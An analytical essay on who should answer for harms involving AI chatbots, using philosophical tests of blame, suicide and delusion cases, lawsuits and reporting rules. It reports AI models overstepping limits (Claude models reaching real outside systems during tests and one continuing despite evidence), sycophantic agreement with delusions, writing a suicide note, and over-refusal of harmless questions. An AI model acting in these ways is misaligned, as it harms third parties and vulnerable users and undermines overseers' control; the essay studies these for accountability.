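The philosopher Joel Feinberg held that people deserve blame for a harm if they caused it and their action was faulty. *Accountability in an Algorithmic Society* (Cooper, Laufer and colleagues, 2022) combines this with a broader idea from the political scientist Mark Bovens. For Bovens, people are accountable if they must explain themselves to a forum, such as a court, a regulator or a journalist, that can question and judge them and may be able to penalize them. People who deserve blame are almost always accountable in this sense, but others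 may be too, because they hold a senior post, can explain what happened or can afford to pay. An employer, for instance, usually has to pay for harm that its staff carelessly cause at work, even if it trained them well.

### Four tests and one student

People commonly use four tests to decide which contributors to a harm should answer for it, and the tests can give different answers. In another invented case, a developer trains a model and sells access to it. The developer finds in testing that the model tends to endorse delusions in long conversations, and warns its customers in writing. An app company turns the model into a companion that remembers everything and rarely disagrees. A university, the deployer, gives the app to students who face a four-month wait for counselling because the state has cut funding. One student comes to believe that his lecturers are plotting against him. The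 companion agrees, and he spends a month in hospital. He had told his parents only that he was sleeping badly.

| | Could have prevented it | Knew or should have known | Could have done so cheaply | Profited |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Developer | Yes, with a better model | Knew of the fault, not of the student | Expensive, but would protect users of every app | Yes, from fees |
| App company | Yes, with a different persona or a check on long chats | Had the warning and the chats | Yes | Yes, from the university's payments |
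| University | Yes, by choosing another app | Should have asked for test results | Yes, before it bought the app | Saved money on counsellors |
| Student | Early on, perhaps | Less and less as he became ill | Early on | No, though he got some company |
| Parents | Perhaps, if they had known | Knew only about the sleep | Only with more information | No |
| State | Perhaps, with a shorter wait | Knew about the waiting list | No, but would help many others | Saved money |

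The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Computing and Moral Responsibility* points out that it makes no sense to blame someone for an accident they could not have avoided by acting differently. This minimum requirement for blame rules out hardly anyone, since all six parties could perhaps have done something to prevent the harm. It also doesn't settle whether they had a duty to do so.

Asking who knew about a risk narrows the list of those who should answer for the harm, but it can reward ignorance. A developer that never tests for delusions has no bad results for a lawyer to find. In *AI safety is not a model property*, the computer scientists Narayanan and Kapoor (2024) describe the same incentive for hacking risks. They note that a developer that discovers criminals could misuse its model, and cannot stop them, would have to admit to releasing it knowingly, so it does better not to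 find out. Holding developers responsible for what they should have known helps, but someone must then decide which tests a careful company would run, such as the test for sycophancy that OpenAI lacked in April 2025.

In *The Costs of Accidents* (1970), the legal scholar Guido Calabresi proposed putting the cost of an accident on whoever could have avoided it most cheaply, which gives that party a reason to take precautions. Who that is can depend on how many harms we count. Suppose the app company could prevent cases like the student's by spending $50,000 on a check for worrying conversations, while the developer would need $2 million to retrain its model. If we consider only the app's own users, the app company can prevent the harm more cheaply. But if 100 apps run on the same model and each would need its own check, retraining costs only $20,000 per app, and the developer can prevent the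 harm more cheaply.

The main objection to Calabresi's test is that it can leave the victim's family to bear the loss. Taking away a teenager's phone costs nothing, but it may not work. According to Megan Garcia's complaint, as summarised in *Garcia v. Character Technologies* (M.D. Fla. 2025), Sewell Setzer's parents took him to a therapist, who did not know about Character.AI and blamed social media. They later confiscated his phone, but he found it after five days. In 1972, Calabresi and Jon Hirschoff suggested asking instead who is best placed to compare the costs of an accident with the costs of avoiding it, and to act on the result. The companies are usually best placed to do this because they have the test results and the logs.

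Profit is a better reason for making someone pay for harm than for thinking they did wrong. Narayanan and Kapoor believe developers have a moral duty to bear some of the costs of harmful uses because they profit from the beneficial ones. But if profit were the only test of wrongdoing, we would excuse a charity that ran the student's app at a loss, however carelessly, and condemn a shareholder who had never heard of the app.

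### Sophie Rottenberg and the duty to raise the alarm

Sophie Rottenberg, a 29-year-old former health policy analyst, died by suicide in Ithaca, New York, in February 2025. NPR's *She told no one about her agony except ChatGPT* (2026) reports that she had moved in with her parents, who had helped her find a therapist and doctors. Her father is a psychologist who studies depression. Her parents, therapist and best friend did not know she was suicidal. Months after her death, the friend found nearly 1,800 pages of conversations with ChatGPT on Rottenberg's laptop.

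Rottenberg had used a prompt from Reddit to make ChatGPT act as a therapist called Harry. According to WKBW, the prompt told the chatbot to keep everything private and not to refer her to professionals. It still advised her to talk to a therapist, make a safety plan and call 988, the American crisis line. When she asked it to write her suicide note, it refused twice but wrote one the third time.

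In *She turned to ChatGPT during a mental health crisis*, Chatterjee (2026) reports that Laura Reiley does not believe ChatGPT caused her daughter's death. But she also thinks that without it, the people around her daughter would have seen more of her distress, and "she might be alive today". If that is right, ChatGPT was a cause under the but-for test. Reiley's two statements are consistent if she means that ChatGPT helped her daughter hide her despair but did not create it.

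There are three possible complaints against ChatGPT here, and each compares what happened with a different alternative:

- *It kept her from confiding in people.* The alternative is no chatbot. If she would have told someone, ChatGPT contributed to her death, but she was deeply ashamed of her illness and might have told nobody.
- *It alerted nobody.* The alternative is a chatbot that could contact someone. This is a failure to prevent harm, and OpenAI is accountable for it only if it had a duty to provide such a feature.
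- *It wrote the note.* The alternative is a third refusal. Writing it was wrong, but she could have written one herself, so it may have made no difference to whether she died.

The case for a duty to raise the alarm is that ChatGPT had introduced itself as Rottenberg's "personal therapist", and a human therapist who read those messages would have had to assess the danger and act on it. The psychologist Ursula Whiteside read the log for NPR and said she would have talked about the suicidal thoughts first, whereas the chatbot responded to whatever Rottenberg had requested. The case against is that people may confide in a chatbot because it is private, and that a detector for something this rare will raise many false alarms. Rottenberg had also chosen the therapist's role for ChatGPT herself, which a company might call misuse but could easily foresee.

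In May 2026, OpenAI added an optional feature to ChatGPT called Trusted Contact. Users name a contact, who must agree to the role. If ChatGPT detects talk of suicide, it encourages the user to reach out to that person, and a small team at OpenAI reviews the situation. If the team sees a serious risk, it sends the contact a short message that includes none of the conversation. Rottenberg had asked for secrecy, so she might never have named anyone. The suicide prevention researcher Holly Wilcox calls the feature a small step in the right direction, but would rather have a trained person join the conversation. This would have protected Rottenberg better, since she wanted to keep her family from knowing, though she could still have left the conversation.

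The tests point to OpenAI more than to Rottenberg's parents, who did almost everything they could with what they knew. OpenAI already had the messages, even if no employee had read them, and could have built an alert. It is therefore reasonable to ask OpenAI why no alert existed, although nobody has shown that the company caused her death. Her parents chose not to sue.

### Many hands, and the person nearest the accident

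Many people contribute to OpenAI's decisions. The political scientist Dennis Thompson wrote about "the problem of many hands" in government, where so many officials contribute to a decision that it is hard to say who is responsible for the result. Helen Nissenbaum applied the idea to computing in 1996. In a passage that Cooper and colleagues quote, she explains that the most visible causes of an accident are often not where the decisions were made.

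For the April 2025 update of GPT-4o, different people changed the reward signals, ran the tests, raised doubts and approved the launch. An app that runs on another company's model involves still more people, who may never have met those who worked on the model. Cooper and colleagues note that it can be hard to tell whether the maker of a general-purpose model failed to state its limits or the customer used it for something unsuitable.

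The main objection is that the involvement of many people can become an excuse. Each engineer might score low on degree of responsibility, which measures how close a cause came to being decisive, but OpenAI as a whole could have stopped the update by itself. Cooper and colleagues consider tracing harm through a chain of components a solvable technical problem. Nissenbaum recommended strict liability, under which the producer pays for harm from a defect even if nobody can prove carelessness. NEBHE's *A Tech Blame Game* warns against the opposite mistake of making one person a scapegoat for the whole group's failure, which strict liability at least avoids.

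The person who answers for the harm is often whoever was closest to the accident. In *Moral Crumple Zones* (2019), the anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish compares this person to the part of a car that crumples in a crash to protect the driver. The human operator takes the blame for technology they had little control over, which protects the technology. Her examples include the operators of the Three Mile Island nuclear plant.

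The people around chatbot users can end up in a position like that of Elish's operators, though the users themselves are not operators in her sense. The Trusted Contact feature, for example, could send a friend a short message with no details. If the friend phones and is told that everything is fine, they may later take the blame for a death that they had little chance of preventing.

The nearest person sometimes did have control, which is the weakness of Elish's idea. In 2018, an Uber test car killed a pedestrian in Arizona while driving itself. American crash investigators found that the safety driver had been looking at her phone and that Uber had managed safety poorly. The driver later pleaded guilty to endangerment, and prosecutors did not charge Uber. Elish's idea helps explain why only she was charged, but it does not make her blameless. A trusted contact's responsibility depends on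 how much the message revealed and what the contact could have done about it.

Iris Marion Young wrote about harms for which it may be wrong to blame anyone. In *Responsibility for Justice* (2011), she imagines Sandy, a single mother who is about to become homeless although no landlord or employer has treated her badly. Many people acting within the rules have together produced a housing market that leaves her without a home. Young argues that everyone who takes part in such a process shares a responsibility to change it, and that those with more power, or who gain more from it, should do more. This responsibility concerns future action and does not imply guilt.

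Isolation often arises in the same way. Nobody decided that the student in the invented case should have no one to talk to. Long working hours, expensive housing and a cut in the counselling budget may all have contributed. On Young's account, the university, the state and the companies that sell to lonely people all have to help change this, whether or not they caused his illness. Martha Nussbaum objects in the book's foreword that people who neglect such a responsibility for years must at some point deserve blame. If they never deserve blame, they have little reason to act on the responsibility.

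### Developer, deployer or institutions

The arguments so far support three rival positions about who should answer first.

Some lawyers argue that developers should be mainly accountable. Advocate Magazine's *ChatGPT will see you now* (2025) calls for product liability suits against AI developers, arguing that the harms are foreseeable results of design and that safer alternatives exist. Its example of a safer alternative is Therabot, a therapy chatbot. In a clinical trial, people with depression had an average 51% reduction in symptoms after using it. Meetali Jain, one of Garcia's lawyers, also spoke of holding tech companies "and their developers" accountable, according to the Center for Humane Technology.

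The best argument for holding the developer responsible is that only the developer can retrain the model. A fault in the weights is present in every app that uses them, and the companies that make those apps cannot find it by inspecting the weights. These companies may also be too small to compensate anyone. Tests in which different models receive the same messages show that a developer's choices greatly affect what a model tells a deluded user.

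In the student's case, however, the developer had warned its customers, and the app company ignored the warning and built a companion that rarely disagreed. If only the developer had to pay, app companies would have little reason to read such warnings. In the magazine's own example, Therabot differs from ChatGPT in its purpose and clinical supervision as well as its training, so its results do not show that the model was what mattered. OpenAI both trains ChatGPT's models and runs the app, so a strong case against OpenAI does not show whether it should be accountable as the developer or as the app company.

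Narayanan and Kapoor provide the best-known argument for holding the deployer responsible instead. Their main example is phishing, in which an email tricks someone into opening a harmful link. The email can be ordinary, and the model that writes it has no access to the page behind the link. Training cannot make the model refuse only the harmful requests, because the harm depends on context it lacks. A companion app's maker has far more of that context. The maker knows whether it is selling to children, chooses the persona and the memory, and can have staff check on someone who has been chatting for nine hours. The same model might be harmless in a different product, such as a maths tutor.

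The analogy with phishing does not fit a companion, because much of the danger is in the conversation. The model receives the student's accusations against his lecturers and writes the replies that agree with them. Narayanan and Kapoor write mainly about misuse but allow for such cases, accepting that it makes sense to study models when people rely too heavily on them for medical advice. They also call the question of responsibility "extremely messy" and do not assign responsibility to deployers alone. A reply, *AI safety is sometimes a model property*, argues that some safety measures belong in the model and others in the product or its setting.

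Holding only deployers accountable fails most clearly when a developer changes the model without warning. If an update like GPT-4o's had reached the student's app overnight, the app company could have tested the previous version thoroughly and still had no chance to prevent the harm.

The third position is that institutions should answer first, because they leave people without care or company. *Human Problems*, written by legal scholars, comes close to this position when it points to underfunded school counselling and families who cannot get treatment. Vaile Wright of the American Psychological Association told NPR that many people feel they would be a burden if they shared their troubles, and that a free chatbot is always available. But Wright holds only part of this position, since she also blames companies for designing chatbots to keep people engaged and wants regulation. The strongest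 argument for the position is that a safer chatbot would leave a lonely person just as lonely, while a counsellor or a friend would also protect them from dangers unrelated to AI.

This fits the student well, since an appointment in the first week might have kept him out of hospital. It fits Setzer much less well, because his parents had noticed he was struggling and he had seen a therapist, but the therapist did not know about the companion app. More care of the same kind might not have uncovered it either. Institutions are also hard to hold to account, because a family can question a company in court but has no comparable way to challenge twenty years of budget decisions.

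In the invented case, the app company should answer first because it had the warning and the chats, and it controlled the persona. If the developer had kept its test results secret, the developer should answer first instead. The university should explain why it offered an untested app in place of a counsellor. The state has to shorten the wait, regardless of who pays for the student's month in hospital.

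### Google's part in *Garcia*

*Garcia v. Character Technologies* was an early test of whether a company can be liable for helping another company build a companion app. The judge had to take Garcia's account of Google's role as true at that stage. Noam Shazeer and Daniel De Freitas, who founded Character Technologies, had developed the language model LaMDA at Google. They wanted to release it to the public in 2021, but Google refused, citing its safety and fairness policies. They left that November. Google began supplying their company with cloud computing in May 2023. In August 2024, about five months after Setzer's death, Google licensed the company's model in a $2.7 billion deal and rehired both founders.

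The judge let Garcia pursue Google as the maker of a component. Under Florida law, such a company is liable if its component was defective and caused the harm, or if it played a substantial part in building the component into the product and this made the product defective. Google would not have been a supplier if Character.AI had only used technology similar to what Google had already published. But Garcia alleged that Character.AI's model was first built at Google, and that Google contributed intellectual property and the specialised computing the app needed.

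The judge also let Garcia argue that Google had aided wrongdoing, a claim that requires substantial help and actual knowledge. Ordinary business services do not count as substantial help. In *Twitter v. Taamneh* (2023), the Supreme Court declined to hold platforms liable for giving a terrorist group the same service they gave everyone else. But Google had allegedly adapted its services to Character Technologies' needs. The judge pointed to Google's internal research on LaMDA's dangers as evidence of knowledge.

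Under that reasoning, the knowledge test can be awkward, because the research that may have led Google to hold LaMDA back also became evidence against Google. Goldman notes that the judge could not yet consider what either company had done since 2021 to fix the problems, and that this evidence might have changed the result.

Garcia also claimed that Google had unjustly enriched itself. The judge held that an indirect benefit, such as access to models trained on users' data, would not support the claim, but direct access to data about users like Setzer might.

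Google told Law360 that it "did not create, design, or manage" the app or any part of it. Garcia's lawyer Matthew Bergman called it historic that a company could be liable for supplying an app's "digital infrastructure". His description overstates the ruling, which also relied on Google's alleged part in creating the model. A company that only rents out standard servers could still argue that it provides a routine service. The companies agreed to settle before anyone tested the evidence about Google.

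### A faulty set-up and a reckless model

Similar questions arise outside mental health. In September 2026, Anthropic published an assessment of four incidents in which its Claude models had gained unauthorised access to other organisations' real systems during security tests. The models had been told that they were in a simulation without internet access, but a mistake in the set-up of the tests, which an outside partner had built, had left them connected.

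In July, Anthropic described the incidents it knew of as closer to operational failures, because the models seemed to believe that their targets were simulated. Its researchers then restarted the models partway through the incidents and changed the evidence they saw. The researchers were most concerned about Claude Mythos 5, which did not meaningfully change its behavior when it was made clearer that the systems were real, and stopped only when the evidence was unmistakable. Anthropic concluded that its models had interpreted evidence in ways that justified carrying on, and had been reckless about the harm they might do.

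Both the set-up and the model helped cause the incidents. Anthropic believes they would not have happened if the tests had been cut off from the internet as intended. But in a simulated version of one incident, Mythos 5 took a severely harmful action about 80% of the time, compared with about 30% for two newer models, so a different model would often have done no harm in the same faulty set-up. Researchers can make this comparison because they can restart a model from a saved point, which they cannot do with a person.

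Anthropic called its own model reckless, but it also traced part of the problem to one of its own decisions. Calling the model reckless might otherwise seem like blaming the computer, which Nissenbaum counted among the barriers to accountability. Anthropic had trained two versions of Mythos 5, one with exercises meant to teach the model to respect limits. It released the version without them, partly because staff found it much more usable, and it now considers removing the exercises a mistake. It had also run the tests without the safeguards it adds to its released models, as is standard in such testing. Anthropic has to answer for how it trained the models, whatever the models did, though the partner may have to answer for the open connection.

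Anthropic was assessing its own conduct, so it also agreed to an investigation by METR, an independent organisation that evaluates AI models. METR can read the transcripts and question employees, who may share confidential information with it. In Bovens's terms, METR is a forum that can demand explanations, although Anthropic does not mention any power to impose penalties. A family that suspects a chatbot of harming someone would usually have to sue to get comparable access to a company's records and staff.

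## How wrong attribution misdirects safety work

A company or government that misjudges what caused a harm may fix the wrong thing. Even if it identifies the cause correctly, it must still decide what to fix first, which also depends on how many people each fix would reach.

The four invented risks show both problems. Suppose one million people use the sycophantic model and 10% of them are isolated. With 20 severe episodes a year per 100,000 isolated users and 3 per 100,000 others, we would expect 20 cases a year among the isolated users and 27 among the rest, or 47 in total. If everyone switched to the cautious model, where the risks are 6 and 2 per 100,000, we would expect 24.

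| Remedy | Cases prevented | Cases prevented if researchers overestimated the model's effect |
|---|---|---|
| Replace the sycophantic model | 23 | 4 |
| End isolation | 17 | 17 |
| Halve isolation | 8.5 | 8.5 |

Among isolated users, isolation accounts for 85% of the episodes and the model for 70%. Replacing the model still prevents more cases than ending isolation would, because it also protects the 900,000 users who are not isolated. If more than a quarter of the users were isolated, ending isolation would prevent more.

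The last column shows what happens if the research was wrong, perhaps because people who were already becoming ill preferred the sycophantic model. Suppose the cautious model's true risks are 16 for isolated users and 3 for the rest. We would then expect 43 cases with the cautious model, so replacing the sycophantic model would prevent only 4. Even halving isolation would prevent more than twice as many.

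The remedy that would prevent the most cases in theory may still be the wrong one to try first. A company can replace a model for everyone within days, but nobody has a comparable way to halve isolation. A befriending scheme that ended isolation for one isolated user in twenty would prevent 0.85 cases a year. Replacing the model could therefore be the better first step even if it prevented only 4 cases a year, provided it was cheap and had no serious side effects.

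### Side effects of safety measures

People who blame a chatbot's replies for a death often want it to refuse to discuss the subject, display a crisis number or turn minors away. Researchers know much more about how chatbots behave under such rules than about what happens to users afterwards.

*Even GPT Can Reject Me* (2025) argues that an abrupt, scripted refusal can feel like rejection to someone in severe distress and leave them more isolated. Some users have called such refusals "arbitrary" and "unsettling", which shows that refusals upset people, but the claim that this leads to serious harm is a prediction.

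Studies have also found signs of excessive caution in chatbots. Zuromski, Meagher and colleagues (2026), in *AI chatbots and youth suicide risk*, review research for Crisis Text Line, an American text-message support service. They cite a study in which many chatbots refused even harmless questions such as "What is suicide?" In another, only 4% of replies to questions about suicide contained evidence-based material on preventing it. They find no research that followed young people over time to see how chatbots affected their suicide risk.

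Crisis referrals are now almost universal. In *What do AI chatbots do after users decline therapeutic redirection*, Nepal, Heo and colleagues (2026) ran 2,550 scripted conversations with 17 chatbots in September 2026. The simulated user disclosed suicidal thoughts, declined outside help up to ten times, and then changed the subject to medieval history. The chatbot's first reply recommended outside help in 99.7% of the conversations, but the chatbots differed widely in how long they kept recommending it. Claude Opus 5.5 nearly always stopped after one refusal, while Gemini 3.7 Flash repeated the recommendation through almost all ten. In each of the five pairs of consecutive versions, the newer one stopped sooner, and the researchers could not tell why.

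The Claude models asked about the user's safety in nearly every reply after a refusal, whereas Gemini 3.7 Flash hardly ever asked once the subject had changed. Giving up sooner is not necessarily worse, but chatbots that did so also tended to present themselves as the user's source of support. Of the replies that urged outside help, only 2% asked what was stopping the user from seeking it. A test that checks only for a crisis number in the first reply would pass all 17 chatbots and miss these differences.

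A helpline number is useful only if people call it. *Seeking Late Night Life Lines* (Ajmani, Ghosh and colleagues, 2025) surveyed 53 American adults who had turned to a chatbot in a mental health crisis. More than half had never tried a helpline, about a third had been unable to reach a professional or a peer at the time, and a third feared that people would judge them. In *Automated Real-Time Tool for Promoting Crisis Resource Use for Suicide Risk (ResourceBot)*, 49 of 74 participants said one reason they would not use a crisis line in future was that they believed it would not help.

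A larger survey about social media, *Experiences of Social Media Platforms’ Policies and Restrictions Related to Self-Harm Content*, is more encouraging. About 34% of respondents had contacted a professional service that platforms recommend in messages about self-harm, although 53% considered these services irrelevant to them. Four in five said they would be more likely to accept help by text than by phone. These figures don't show how many people would have sought help without a message.

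### Shutting minors out

When Character.AI announced in October 2025 that it would bar under-18s from open-ended chats, Bloomberg Government's *Character.AI Age Limit Sparks Doubt It Will Solve Chatbot Issues* (2025) reported questions about how the company would check ages. In *How Policymakers Should (and Shouldn’t) Address Chatbot Safety for Children*, a paper from an American technology think tank, Ambrose (2026) lists blanket bans among the ineffective ideas that lawmakers have borrowed from social media rules. These doubts and criticisms are forecasts and opinions.

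The company behind Character.AI filed for bankruptcy in October 2026. According to its filings, as reported in KQED's *Your Chatbot Just Went Bankrupt. What Happens Now to Your User Data?*, at least 2 million of its roughly 12 million monthly users were minors. This does not prove that the ban failed, because the company had told Fortune (2025) that teenagers could still make videos and stories with its characters. *Restoration, Exploration and Transformation* (2026) describes signing up with a false age as easy, but its evidence that teenagers still get in is anecdotal.

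Some teenagers say they lost support because of restrictions. In *A Responsive Present, a Shared Past, a Social Other* (2026), one wrote that an app had "helped me manage my mental health" before its age limit barred them from using it. Another described a chatbot that continued with sexual language after learning that the user was underage. A ban would remove both the support and the abuse, and neither account shows which matters more across all teenagers.

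Some users have moved to apps with fewer safeguards. The Bureau of Investigative Journalism's *Meet the developers cashing in on AI intimacy* (2026) interviewed four developers of small companion apps, several of whom had recruited on Reddit among people leaving Character.AI. One of them, Minh Luong, said he gained his first 10,000 users largely by commenting on Reddit posts. His app let people plug in models without safety guardrails. Many of the platforms the Bureau reviewed check a user's age only with a tickbox, and one popular chatbot was looking for a "perfect suicide partner".

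The interviews show that some people moved, but not how many or what happened to them. The number could matter a lot. In the invented example, suppose 100,000 of the million users dislike the cautious model and leave for an app with twice the sycophantic model's risks. If 10% of those who leave are isolated, replacing the model prevents 16 cases instead of 23. If half are isolated, it prevents only 4.

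### Losing GPT-4o

OpenAI's retirement of GPT-4o also hurt some users. *The User Side of AI Model Lifecycles* (Wu, 2026) analysed 61,846 public posts with the hashtag #keep4o from 6,270 accounts between August 2025 and March 2026. Of the posts that gave a reason for keeping the model, 37% cited trust, emotional support or a continuing relationship, and 28% complained that nothing equivalent was available. One user quoted in *Please, don't kill the only model that still feels human* (2026) credited GPT-4o with saving them from anxiety and depression. A Japanese user in *The GPT-4o Shock* (2025) had "cried all morning" after the switch to GPT-5.

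Posts under a protest hashtag can't show how common such grief was or how long it lasted. The study of Reddit communities by Do and colleagues comes closer to measuring an effect, because it found that anxious language rose after companies changed or withdrew chatbots.

Many of the protesters said that newer models had lost GPT-4o's empathy. Keeman and Keeman (2026), in *Empathy Is Not What Changed*, tested this by running 14 scripted conversations five times each on GPT-4o and two later OpenAI models. A language model scored the replies from 1 to 10.

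| Average score | GPT-4o | GPT-5-mini |
|---|---|---|
| Empathy | 8.73 | 8.83 |
| Detecting a crisis | 8.41 | 9.20 |
| Avoiding unsafe advice | 9.70 | 9.28 |

Two of the three differences were significant, but the difference in empathy was not. In a conversation about panic attacks, GPT-5-mini scored 7.64 for avoiding unsafe advice, two points below GPT-4o. Replacing the model therefore introduced a new weakness along with the improvement.

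The test does not show that the protesters imagined the change. Keeman and Keeman used GPT-4o through the API, which may have served a different version from ChatGPT, and their grader may not have measured what users valued. Someone can also grieve for a familiar companion even if the replacement is just as kind. A company that recognises this might give more notice or help people move their saved conversations, without keeping a model that misses crises.

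### When "misuse" becomes the explanation

A company that blames the user has much less reason to change its product. OpenAI pleaded misuse in *Raine*, for example. If a company believes that misuse fully explains a death, the obvious responses are a stricter rule or a clearer warning, and its engineers have no reason to look for a fault in the product. If a court agrees, the company also avoids paying compensation. The product then stays the same for the next user in a similar state of mind.

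For decades, tobacco companies defended themselves by telling juries that smokers knew the risks and chose to smoke. In *Cipollone v. Liggett* (1988), a federal jury in New Jersey assigned 80% of the responsibility to Rose Cipollone, who had smoked for about 40 years and died of lung cancer. Because of that share, the company owed her estate nothing for failing to warn her.

In the 1990s, almost every American state sued the tobacco industry to recover what it had spent on treating smokers. Because the plaintiffs were states, it was hard for the industry to argue that they had chosen the risk. The settlements cost the industry hundreds of billions of dollars and changed how companies marketed and sold cigarettes, according to *The lawsuits that could give AI its Big Tobacco moment* (Stan, 2026), which compares those suits with the ones against chatbot companies. The comparison is limited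 because scientists had shown that smoking causes lung cancer long before the tobacco trials, and nobody has comparable evidence that chatbots cause suicide or psychosis.

The history of the painkiller OxyContin shows why it is a mistake to blame only the users or to fix only the product. In 2001, Richard Sackler, then president of Purdue Pharma, wrote in an email that the company should "hammer on the abusers" of the drug, whom he called the culprits. That view gave Purdue little reason to examine its tablets or its marketing. In 2010, the company made the tablets harder to crush, and misuse of OxyContin fell, but the change did not treat users' addiction. The economists Abby Alpert, David Powell and Rosalie Pacula later found that many users had switched to heroin, and that heroin deaths rose most in states where OxyContin misuse had been most common.

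If OpenAI had blamed users for the sycophantic update of April 2025, it would have had no reason to restore the earlier version, reconsider the reward signal based on users' ratings, or start testing for sycophancy before a launch. It could have pointed out that people had given flattering replies a thumbs-up, and that anyone who disliked those replies could have asked for blunter ones in custom instructions. Teaching people to distrust flattery might have protected some of them, but it would not have changed the model.

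Some faults are also invisible to the people they endanger. In one of Keeman and Keeman's conversations, a simulated minor discloses self-harm. GPT-4o scored 3.6 out of 10 for recognising the crisis in the early messages, while GPT-5-mini never scored below 7.8. A frightened child can't be expected to notice that a chatbot has missed the danger. Blaming the child's isolation or the shortage of counsellors might lead to useful spending, but that spending would not have fixed the model's failure to recognise the crisis.

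### When one model takes all the blame

Retiring a model removes its weights, but the company may still have the incentives that shaped them, such as the wish to give users answers they like. After the April 2025 update, OpenAI said it would change its training, but outsiders cannot see how much users' approval now counts in it.

In the tests by Moore and colleagues, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Grok 4.20 also produced delusional replies, and did so more often than GPT-4o did when the researchers reran it. Retiring GPT-4o did not help the users of those models.

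Developers of companion apps have incentives that don't depend on which model they use. Luong told the Bureau that everything encourages developers to make people spend more time in their apps. Another developer, Noé Campo, built a system that he could keep using with a different model. It emails users who have been away for several days, with messages such as "I miss you, is your boss still annoying you?"

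Blaming a single character is an even narrower mistake. Shortly after Megan Garcia sued over the death of her son, Sewell Setzer, reporters found many other Character.AI chatbots devoted to suicide (Dupré, 2026, *We Investigated Character.AI and Found a Horror Show. Now It's Bankrupt*). Some claimed expertise in suicide prevention but romanticised suicide in role-play, and one discouraged a reporter from contacting a crisis line. Removing the character Setzer had talked to would have left the others in place.

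A law can be too narrow if it covers only the kind of product involved in a famous case. *Google is helping write AI chatbot safety laws* (McQue, 2026) reports that technology companies are trying to shape state chatbot rules so that some of their key products are exempt. A girl in a North Carolina lawsuit reached Gemini through a search engine, and a law about companion apps might not cover that kind of access.

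### Do publicised deaths crowd out other risks?

Some people worry that suicides linked to chatbots draw effort away from other dangers of AI, such as models that help attackers or escape human control. This is plausible, because a safety team that spends a month on how chatbots reply to people in crisis cannot spend that month on other work.

Ambrose counted nearly 100 chatbot safety bills that state legislators had introduced by August 2026. But that number does not show that the legislators would otherwise have written bills about other risks, because they might have written nothing about AI.

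The deaths also appear to help wider AI safety efforts. The physicist and AI safety campaigner Max Tegmark told Axios that the lawsuits could break "the taboo that AI must always be unregulated", according to *Judges may shape AI safety before Congress does*. He conceded that the resulting rules might be narrower than the broad safety testing some people want. A Utah bill, which the White House opposed, sought to require AI developers to disclose both safety plans and child-protection plans. Some of the eight states that sued OpenAI in October 2026 used the same cases to seek limits on self-improving AI.

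These examples show that the two causes can advance together, but Tegmark's view is a forecast, and a few bills and lawsuits don't establish a trend. None of them measures budgets or research effort. Without such data, the claim that attention to these deaths crowds out other work is a guess. Testing it would mean comparing how much money and staff time companies, funders and regulators gave to each risk before and after the first publicised deaths, and allowing for the growth of AI safety work as a whole.

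Safety work also neglects less visible harms. A death often leads to a lawsuit and press coverage, while an eating disorder that slowly worsens usually leads to neither. In the Danish hospital records, at most 17 of the 38 cases of possible harm involved delusions, suicidality or self-harm, and the rest would rarely make the news.

Publicity can also direct protection towards one group of users. In September 2026, California's governor signed SB 1119, a law named after Adam Raine. It limits how long minors can talk to chatbots and requires companies to alert parents to threats of self-harm (Lecher, 2026, *California enacts laws restricting chatbots and banning teens from ‘addictive’ social media*). Raine was 16, but other suits against OpenAI concern the deaths of adults, and companies could not sensibly alert the parents of most adults in a crisis.

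### Better records

Many of these mistakes start with records that cover only one layer. A transcript doesn't show how the user was sleeping, and a hospital file rarely identifies the model. A useful incident report would cover the model, its deployment and the conditions around it.

| Layer | What to record | Mistake it helps to prevent |
|---|---|---|
| Model behaviour | The version behind every reply, and the good replies as well as the bad | Blaming a model that did not write the reply |
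| Deployment design | The system prompt, memory, persona, age setting, safety alerts and what staff did about them | Retiring a model because of a faulty feature |
| Surrounding conditions | Illness, drugs, sleep, isolation and access to care, with dates | Treating a result of heavy use as its cause |

In September 2025, the head of ChatGPT confirmed that the system could switch models in the middle of a sensitive conversation, regardless of which one the user had chosen. A log labelled GPT-4o may therefore contain another model's replies in the sensitive exchanges that matter most.

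Old versions can also disappear. Wu notes that in February 2026 OpenAI withdrew from its API the continually updated copy of ChatGPT's GPT-4o. The latest fixed version available to developers dates from November 2024, so outside researchers cannot rerun the GPT-4o that ChatGPT users had in 2025. Companies could solve both problems by labeling each reply with the exact model version and keeping the old weights for investigators.

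Researchers also need the chats themselves, and it is unclear what will happen to Character.AI's chats now that the company is bankrupt. Disney has offered $20 million to license some of the company's technology, but KQED reports that the deal leaves out users' data and chats. Another buyer could acquire the data and chats, although 46 states and territories are investigating the company and might need them as evidence.

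Researchers should have access to users' conversations only with consent. Campo's app promised that conversations were private and encrypted, but he could read all of them. Users could choose in advance to share their chats with approved researchers after a crisis, and name someone to decide for them if they died. People who agree may differ from those who refuse, so researchers would still have to check whether their sample was typical.

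From July 2027, California's SB 243, a 2025 law on companion chatbots, will require companies to report each year how many times they referred users to crisis services, and to describe their procedures for handling suicidal thoughts. They will not have to report which version of the chatbot was running, what the user's circumstances were, or whether anyone called the crisis line. A rise in referrals could mean that more users were in distress, that the company had improved its detection, or that more people were using the app. Every chatbot that Nepal and colleagues tested made a referral, so the count will also be of little use for judging how well each one handled the rest of the conversation.

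The EU AI Act covers events closer to the harm itself. Its definition of a serious incident includes one in which an AI system directly or indirectly leads to a death or serious harm to someone's health. Providers of systems classed as high-risk must report such incidents to national authorities, but an ordinary chatbot or companion app will often fall outside that class. Developers of the most powerful general-purpose models must separately document serious incidents and report them, with possible remedies, to the EU's AI Office. A small company that builds a companion app on someone else's model does not have that second duty. Neither duty requires a full account of the user's isolation, sleep or access to care.

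The Act's definition also makes the report depend on a judgement about cause. For high-risk systems, the reporting deadline starts when the provider establishes a causal link between the system and the incident, or a reasonable likelihood of one. A company that attributes a death to the user's illness may conclude it has nothing to report, so disputed cases are the most likely to go unreported. Drug-safety systems avoid this by collecting reports of suspected reactions first and judging the cause afterwards. Chatbot companies could do the same by reporting every death or psychiatric admission they learn of that followed heavy use, whatever they believe caused it.
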